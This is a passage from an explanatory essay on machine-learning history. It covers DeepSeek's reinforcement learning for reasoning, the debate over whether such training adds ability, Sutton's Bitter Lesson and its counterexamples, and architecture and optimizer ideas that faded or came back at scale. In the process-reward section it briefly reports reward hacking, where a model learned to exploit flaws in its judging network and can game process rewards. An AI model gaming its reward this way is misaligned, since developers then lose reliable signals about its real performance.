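If two of eight answers in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about 2.65, so the method reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

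For each answer the update maximizes

min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*) · *A*) − *β* · KL

where *A* is the advantage and *r* is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps *r* within a set range, so the model gains nothing by making a good answer vastly more likely in one go. The last term is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older algorithm, PPO, also needs a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That is hard when the model may later take back what it has written.

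Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, including those in wrong turns that the model later corrected. The method can still reinforce useful habits because it averages over many answers. Suppose half the answers include a check of the result, and that these are right 30% of the time while the others are right 20% of the time. Answers with a check then have an average advantage of about 0.12, and those without have about −0.12. The signal is weak in any single group, but DeepSeek trained on about 5.3 million answers.

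### Results and failed alternatives

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote among several answers. DeepSeek-V3, which the company had built from the same base with conventional methods, scored 39.2%. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero's training run cost $202,000, not counting the base model.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward gave no credit for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as at the start, and DeepSeek described one passage in which the model stopped and rethought its solution as "an aha moment for us". Part of this increase in word counts arose because longer answers contain more of most words. "Wait" also became frequent only after step 8,000, close to the point where DeepSeek doubled the maximum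 length of an answer. DeepSeek said that this change made both length and accuracy jump.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. It also scored 75% on the 2025 exam, which came out after its training, so it had not simply memorized old problems.

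DeepSeek's attempt to use process rewards failed because the team found it hard to define a step and judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the network that did the judging. Tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, failed because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and the network meant to guide the search was difficult to train. DeepSeek gave no scores for either attempt and warned that its failures do not prove the ideas unworkable. Work on them continues. *VeriGate* (2026) still credits process rewards with making learning more efficient, though it accepts that models can game them, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judging network with fixed checks that a program can run on each step.

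The old worry about unsound reasoning also remains. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes two tests of a chain of thought. One cuts the reasoning short at various points to see whether the model's answer changes. The other gives the reasoning to a second model to see whether it leads clearly to one answer. As the title indicates, a model can earn rewards without passing these tests.

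### Whether the training adds ability

Several researchers argued in 2025 that little of this was new. Zichen Liu and others reported that base models already reflect on their own work before any such training. Consistent with this, DeepSeek noted that its base model had been trained on much written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models, and concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Some researchers reported gains from random rewards, which would be odd if the rewards were teaching new skills.

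Yue and others made the argument with repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Yue and others found that training raised models' scores on few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and solved more problems. For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of ten problems. It nearly always fails a given problem on a single try, but in 1,024 tries at each it would almost certainly solve all ten. A trained model that always solves eight of them and never solves the other two scores 80% whether it gets one try or 1,024. On this reading, the training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

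One reply is that right answers after a thousand tries are poor evidence of ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen and others found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison. Mingjie Liu and others reported that much longer training does widen the range of problems a model can solve. Also, someone who wants a problem solved usually can't tell which of 1,024 answers is correct, so a model that is right the first time is far more useful to them.

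In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 math problems. Most often, scores on one try rose and scores on 1,024 tries fell, as Yue and others had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, training raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% on 1,024 tries. On the 2025 AIME, the 1,024-try score rose for one model and fell for the other. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the effect on one coding benchmark.

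They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that training added new ability, because a strategy that the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

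More sampling would not fully settle the question, because a strategy can always be too rare for the sample to detect. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from 0.05% to 0.5% per try, the chance of solving it within 1,024 tries would rise from 40% to 99%, even though the model could already solve it before training. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies can alone produce gains or losses of this kind. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries can solve it in principle, but for most purposes, training that makes it succeed half the time has added an ability.

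### Forecasting the gains

Once the method worked, researchers began to fit curves to it. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits reinforcement learning better:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems solved after *C* chip-hours of computing, *R*₀ the starting level and *A* the ceiling. *M* is the amount of computing that yields half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with *M* at 10,000 chip-hours and *B* at 1. It would reach 24% after 1,000 chip-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. The researchers fitted their curves to results on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems and left out roughly the first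 1,500 chip-hours of each run.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on other tasks. They fitted the S-curve and a simpler formula, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points, to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, using nearly twice the computing. Both formulas predicted math scores and overall averages well, but coding and planning less reliably. The two curves were often nearly identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on math alone stayed closer to the simple formula, while the run on math and code leveled off as the S-curve implied. The first 200 steps were enough to forecast step 350 fairly well, but not to determine how high the ceiling was.

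Cheng and colleagues extrapolated their curves by only a factor of two in computing power, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000 to forecast GPT-4's loss. A curve fitted to the start of a run also can't help developers decide whether to begin that run.

### Why it had not worked earlier

Uesato and colleagues had already nearly halved their model's error rate with outcome rewards in 2022, but nobody had published the same approach working on much harder problems, with reasoning that ran to thousands of tokens.

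Weak base models were probably the main obstacle. A model learns from a question only if some of its answers are right and others are wrong. R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6% on the AIME. If all the questions were equally hard, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer at that rate. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% would, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in current models on unfamiliar subjects or styles of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained with about 5.6 times as much computation as Chinchilla, the kind of model Uesato and colleagues used, and on much more mathematics and code.

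The method also needs many problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not grade them reliably. When it used a reward model to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. *SARL* (2026) still describes this dependence on checkable answers as a bottleneck. Computing power for the reinforcement learning seems to have mattered less. R1-Zero needed 512 chips for about eight days, which large companies could have supplied in 2022, though they would have had to use them on weaker base models.

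There is no record of anyone estimating beforehand how likely R1-Zero's result was. Someone who knew Uesato and colleagues' work could reasonably have expected outcome rewards to improve final answers, but had little basis for predicting a rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's own early trials would have misled them, because models with 7 and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful gain on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The team felt confident enough to scale up only after a model with about 30 billion parameters gave promising results. But size was not the whole explanation. DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics that predates o1 and so could not have learned from its answers. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. A team that had tested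 only the first 7-billion-parameter model would have gotten a clear negative result, with no way of knowing that the method would work on a different model of the same size.

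## General learning methods against built-in human knowledge

DeepSeek tried two elaborate ways of guiding its model's reasoning and got its results from a much simpler one. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued years earlier that AI research usually goes this way. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, contrasts methods that encode what people know about a problem with general methods that improve as they get more computing power. He makes four claims about the history of the field:

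1. Researchers keep trying to put their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computing to search and learning.

Search means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game, and learning means adjusting a system using data or experience. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A program that searches or learns can use the extra computing to improve, but a set of hand-written rules gets no better.

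Many researchers now use the essay to make predictions. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) describes people at leading AI companies judging whether an idea will work by asking if it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from more computing. If the rule were reliable, they could reject some ideas without running the experiments.

### Chess, speech, vision and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Sutton, most computer chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when deep search won. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. The match is good evidence for the power of search, but not for leaving out human knowledge, because Deep Blue contained a lot of it. The program examined more than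 100 million positions a second and evaluated them using thousands of features its designers had chosen, and grandmasters had prepared its openings.

Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a hidden sequence of sounds and estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and to produce a given stretch of audio. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades they came to dominate language processing too. Deep learning later replaced parts of these systems. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft used a deep network to match audio to speech sounds and kept the hidden Markov model for the rest, which cut the share of wrong words in transcripts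 of phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

The change in computer vision was more sudden. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program could make five guesses about what each photograph showed, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, using visual features that people had designed. A forecaster who expected the same gain again would have predicted 23.4% for 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won that year with 15.3%, using a deep network that learned its own features, while the runner-up had 26.2%.

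In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

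DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. This is the best evidence among Sutton's older cases, because only the source of the network's knowledge changed. However, Go is unusually well suited to learning without human examples, because a program given the rules can play any number of games and always determine who won.

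Coulom's guess is a rare record of what someone expected beforehand. Sutton's evidence for chess and speech is his own account of researchers' attitudes, written decades later.

### OpenAI's programming systems

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each of its subtasks. The maximum was 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

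OpenAI entered the live contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. People had also designed a strategy for choosing what it submitted:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It created 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests. The researchers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
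4. The system submitted the best program from the best group, rotating through the subtasks and starting with the hardest.

Grouping reduced the number of submissions wasted on programs that behaved identically.

Afterwards, OpenAI gave the same problems to o3, a later and more general model. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem without dividing it into subtasks, and the researchers submitted the 50 that took the most computing to produce.

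| System | Submissions per problem | Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computing used | 395.64 |

The hand-designed strategy added 57 points, but o1-ioi still finished in the middle of the field. Its score with 10,000 submissions roughly indicates what it could have achieved by choosing almost perfectly among its programs. o3 beat that score with 50 submissions, so it must have written better programs.

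o3 had also learned part of the strategy without being programmed to use it. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the outputs of the two.

OpenAI found a similar ranking on Codeforces, a contest website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players. The original o1 had a rating of 1673, and extra training on programming raised it to 1807. Rejecting any program that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. That simple filter accounted for more than half of the 541-point gain over o1. o3 reached 2724 without the strategy. Under the usual rating formula, its 510-point lead over that system gives it an expected score of about 95% in a head-to-head contest.

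The comparison was not controlled, because o3 was trained with more computing power and more recent data than o1-ioi, although OpenAI checked that the olympiad problems were not in that data. The researchers also did not report a score for o3 with the hand-designed strategy. Their results show that a better model can beat a worse one that uses such a strategy, but the strategy might have raised o3's score too.

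Such strategies remained useful a year later. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) also generated many programs, grouped them by behavior, ranked them and rotated through submissions. With this method, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with publicly available parameters to reach gold-medal level, on the 2025 problems. This result fits well with Sutton's second claim, that human knowledge helps in the short term.

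### The change of method at the mathematical olympiad

AI systems also became more general at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs for six problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

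A year later, a version of Google's Gemini read the original problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. It scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, without any tools. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the model was not built for the olympiad and that its result surprised even many researchers at the company.

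By 2026, general models were getting full marks at the maths Olympiad. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model solved all six problems without tools. It made four attempts at each, and a panel of AI models judged all 24 proofs correct. Human experts graded six of the proofs and gave them full marks. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) also announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. RedNote's model was the lightest in a family of three (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

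The 2025 systems differed in how general they were. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said the company's model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Google gave Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general advice on how to approach olympiad questions. This material is also human knowledge, though Google supplied it as text instead of writing it into the program.

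People also disagreed about how surprising the gold medals were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that models available months earlier already had much of the necessary ability. But the models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems scored below 40%, far below the 83% (35 points) that earned gold.

Meanwhile, formal systems kept improving. The start-up Harmonic posted computer-checkable proofs for five of the 2025 Olympiad problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that a formal prover solved all 12 problems of the Putnam, a hard university contest, eight of them within the exam time. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) reports that a specialized geometry system ran on simpler hardware than its US competitors and took less than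 half the time.

AlphaProof relied on the search and learning that Sutton recommends. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and trained on millions of problems. It shows that a system can be specialized without containing much human knowledge about how to solve the problems. AlphaGeometry 2 is a better example of what Sutton warns against, because it depended on an engine that applies rules of geometry.

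### Objections and counterexamples

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successes of deep learning moved human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it. His main example is the convolutional network, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. It applies the same small filters everywhere in an image because its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere. A network without this design would need far more computing to learn the same fact. Brooks adds that people choose the network and the training method for each problem, and that labeling millions of images is another way of building in human knowledge.

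Brooks also thinks that networks perform worse when designers leave knowledge out. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different kinds of light.

He also objected that slower progress in chips and high power consumption would make Sutton's approach impractical. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. His forecast was wrong for large models. GPT-3 appeared the next year, and companies have kept buying more chips since. The objection is stronger for small robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

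AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument. Jumper and colleagues (2021) built knowledge from biology and physics into the network's design. The network compares the sequence with those of related proteins, since amino acids that change together over evolution are often close together in space. It also considers amino acids three at a time, because the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other team.

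The built-in knowledge probably helped because there were fewer than 200,000 known structures to learn from, and each new one takes laboratory work. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped some of this knowledge, including the special treatment of rotations, but kept the steps that process amino acids in groups of three. So far, then, Sutton's third claim fits some parts of the design but not others.

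Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, so they contain less built-in knowledge about images than convolutional networks do. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images but better when trained on 300 million. Many researchers concluded that convolution was useful only when data were scarce. Smith and colleagues (2023) then trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. These networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

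Sutton came to doubt that language models are a good example of his lesson. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he accepted that they use massive computing but said they also put in human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. Brooks had made a similar point about labeled images. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build such systems, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and his co-founder consider training on AI-generated data "a big mistake". If Sutton is right, progress in language models should level off, but there is no sign of that yet in pretraining loss, which fell faster during 2026.

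### Using the lesson to make predictions

Sutton chose his cases in 2019, when he knew how each had ended. If general methods had won only ten of twenty such contests, he could still have written an essay about the ten wins. The essay doesn't list the contests that general methods lost, which readers would also need to judge how reliable the rule is.

It is also unclear which methods count as general. Sutton cites modern vision systems in support of his argument, though he acknowledges that they keep convolution, and Brooks cites the same systems against it. Karpathy describes people who assume that language models follow Sutton's lesson, but Sutton is not so sure. Two people who accept the lesson could therefore make opposite forecasts.

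Sutton's forecast is also vague about timing, so it can't be proven wrong. He expects computing to matter over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", yet by his own account Go took 20 years longer than chess.

If "general" means having less built-in knowledge, the rule makes some testable predictions. It would have correctly predicted the success of learned visual features in 2012 and of AlphaGo Zero. It also implies that vision transformers should outperform convolutional networks once data and computing are plentiful, but in 2023 they only matched them. For the 2020 protein contest, it would have predicted a win for a plainer network than the one that won. In DeepSeek's case, it would have been right that final-answer rewards would work but wrong that tree search would, a prediction that follows from Sutton's enthusiasm for search.

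For a fair test, judges would have to rate each system's built-in knowledge of the task before anyone knows which system wins.

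## Promising ideas that did not pay off at scale

Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first and gets in the way later, and his account fits many other kinds of ideas. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model because large runs cost too much, but an idea that does well there can still be useless in a large model.

One reason a promising idea can fail to pay off at scale is that its advantage over the standard method may shrink as computing power grows. Suppose the standard method has a reducible loss of 1 in a small test, and this loss falls as *C*^−0.10, where *C* is computing power relative to that test. A new method starts 5% lower, at 0.95, but its loss falls as *C*^−0.09. The two methods are level at about 170 times the computing power, and at 10,000 times the new method's reducible loss is 4% higher. Few small experiments could detect a difference of 0.01 in the exponent.

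The small test may also have been unfair. Researchers often tune the settings of their own method more carefully than those of the baseline, the standard method they compare it with. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% difference in a language model's loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing power. A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore make a new method look far more efficient than it is.

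Other ideas reduce the number of training steps but suit the hardware badly, because each step takes longer or requires more communication between chips. Still others provide a benefit that more data would also provide. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared image networks by how closely their activity resembles that of the primate visual system. Convolutional networks resembled it fairly well even before training, but networks with less built-in structure largely caught up when they had enough data.

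### Changes to the Transformer

The best-known comparison is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021). The team, mostly at Google, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. They pretrained each version on the same web text, fine-tuned it on three language tasks and separately trained it to translate. The standard model had 223 million parameters, and the team kept nearly all settings the same across versions.

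Of the 51 versions of the Transformer in Narang and colleagues' results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard one, some only barely. Most of the changes that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. The team wrote that they were surprised so few helped, since the original papers had reported improvements. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. These changes lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model reached 2.182 after the same amount of training.

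Five of the 15 successful versions used gated activation functions. An activation function transforms the numbers inside a layer, and a gated one computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. Noam Shazeer, who proposed several of these functions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), offered no explanation for why they work and credited "divine benevolence". Gated functions are now standard, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons they work as poorly understood.

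In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer changes to the Transformer in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the standard model three times to measure how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Even if none of the 19 changes helped, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, only two changes produced a significant improvement. Training with one of them, HybridNorm, then broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

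The other results at 3 billion parameters are more favorable than the paper's title suggests. Seven more changes that had looked at least slightly promising finished training, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. A combination that had ranked seventh at the smaller size came first. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better.

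### Rankings that change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models, covering ten designs at several sizes. The table gives scores for three of the designs on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Size | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
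| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | not tested |

Tay and colleagues found that the standard Transformer improved fastest as computing power increased, although it was not the best design at every size. The Evolved Transformer scored highest at the small size, but its lead is doubtful because it had 79 million parameters and the standard model had 60 million. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer used about 12% more computing power than the standard model and scored three points lower.

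The Evolved Transformer came from architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. Early versions of this method took thousands of days of chip time. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared these programs with a simple form of random search, which picks designs at random, trains them briefly and drops the worst. On a standard collection of newspaper text, random search reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search program. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. Another program, DARTS, still did better. But when all the random designs shared one set of weights, so that testing each took much less computation, random search set a record on the text and came close to DARTS on the images. Earlier papers had let random search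 try only a few designs, which made it look worse. People had also chosen the building blocks for the designs, and most of the benefit probably came from those choices.

### Faster optimizers

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, scales each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the adjustment to a layer's weights as a single matrix, or grid of numbers, *M*. One can write any matrix as

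*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* describe a set of independent directions and Σ gives the strength of each. Muon replaces *M* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, both become 1, and training no longer neglects the weaker one.

Many papers claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one separately. It measured speed by how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss. Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines, since tuning just the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the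 speedup from the best ones, including Muon, had fallen to about 1.1 times. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Explicit forecasts that an idea will fade are rare, and so far the evidence is mostly against this one about Muon. When Qiu and colleagues used rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for model size, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these rules, its advantage quickly vanished. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues found that Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW in a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of the leading Chinese models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. None of this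 tests the forecast exactly, because the forecast was for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter.

Muon's advantage also depends on the measure. The 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored higher than its AdamW counterpart on coding tests, averaging 63.5% versus 59.0%, but lower on mathematics, averaging 80.8% versus 84.0%. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in image and video generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon made more progress per step at every size, but its slower steps canceled some or all of the gain in training time. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon.

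*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that a proposed improvement to Muon lost about 90% of its advantage in small models when the baseline was equally well tuned. But the remaining advantage grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as the models became eight times larger, so someone who had checked only the small models might have dismissed a real effect.

### Three ideas and what people expected of them

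Capsule networks had a clearer rationale than gated activation functions. A capsule is a group of units that together describe one part of an image, including its position and angle. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton had each capsule predict the outputs of the capsules in the next layer and send more of its signal to those whose outputs were close to its predictions. For example, if a nose capsule and a mouth capsule predicted a face in the same place, both would send more of their signal to the same face capsule.

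Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones. Their inventors were hopeful but expected capsules to need many more small insights before they could beat established methods. The amount of computation required turned out to be a serious obstacle. *DeepCaps* (2019) explains that the original routing procedure had to connect every capsule in one layer to every capsule in the next, which made deep networks impractical. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) says slow routing kept capsules from being used on large tasks such as ImageNet. Researchers found procedures that needed less computation, but capsules never displaced convolutional networks.

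Layer-by-layer pretraining faded because more data made it unnecessary. In 2006 Hinton and others showed that deep networks, which were then very hard to train, learned much better if their layers were first trained one at a time on unlabeled data. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton skipped this step for simplicity in their winning 2012 ImageNet entry, but wrote, "we expect that it will help". In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton concluded that it was needed only for small datasets. Pretraining on unlabeled data later became the basis of language models, but with all the layers trained together.

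In 2024, Ziming Liu and others proposed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks as a promising alternative to ordinary networks. They learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They did well on small scientific problems, but their inventors noted that they were usually ten times slower to train. Within months, Yu, Yu and Wang compared the two kinds of network using equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and audio, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks did better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks caught up on formulas when they used the same kind of curve as their activation function.

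### Ideas that came back

A failure at one scale can be as misleading as a success. DeepSeek's attempts to use process rewards and tree search failed, but it did not treat those failures as final.

Mixture-of-experts models divide part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token. The idea dates from 1991, but in 2021 Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer wrote that complexity, communication overhead and unstable training had limited its use. They proposed a simpler version, the Switch Transformer, which was among the 15 successes in Narang and colleagues' study.

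Tay and colleagues found that for every tenfold increase in computing, the loss of standard Transformers fell by 0.54, while that of Switch Transformers fell by only 0.23. But their large Switch model had a lower loss than the large standard model (1.56 compared with 1.61) and used two-thirds of the computing. Only the largest Switch model did badly, and the team warned in a footnote that they had scaled it poorly. Without it, the figure for the Switch models in the main results is about 0.50. Anyone who relied on the published 0.23 might have given up on a design that many leading models now use, including DeepSeek-V3.

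Linear attention has had mixed results. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles, but the summary can lose details that the model needs later. Tay and colleagues found that Performer, which uses linear attention, gained little from increased size, and they called designs like it high-risk.

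Developers have since combined linear attention with ordinary attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released in October 2025, has three linear attention layers for each layer of ordinary attention. The 72-billion-parameter model that Khona and colleagues trained combines ordinary attention with Mamba layers, which, like linear attention, keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had built a mostly linear model, returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model, also released in October 2025. It explained that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning had become clear only at larger scale.

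### Where the gains came from

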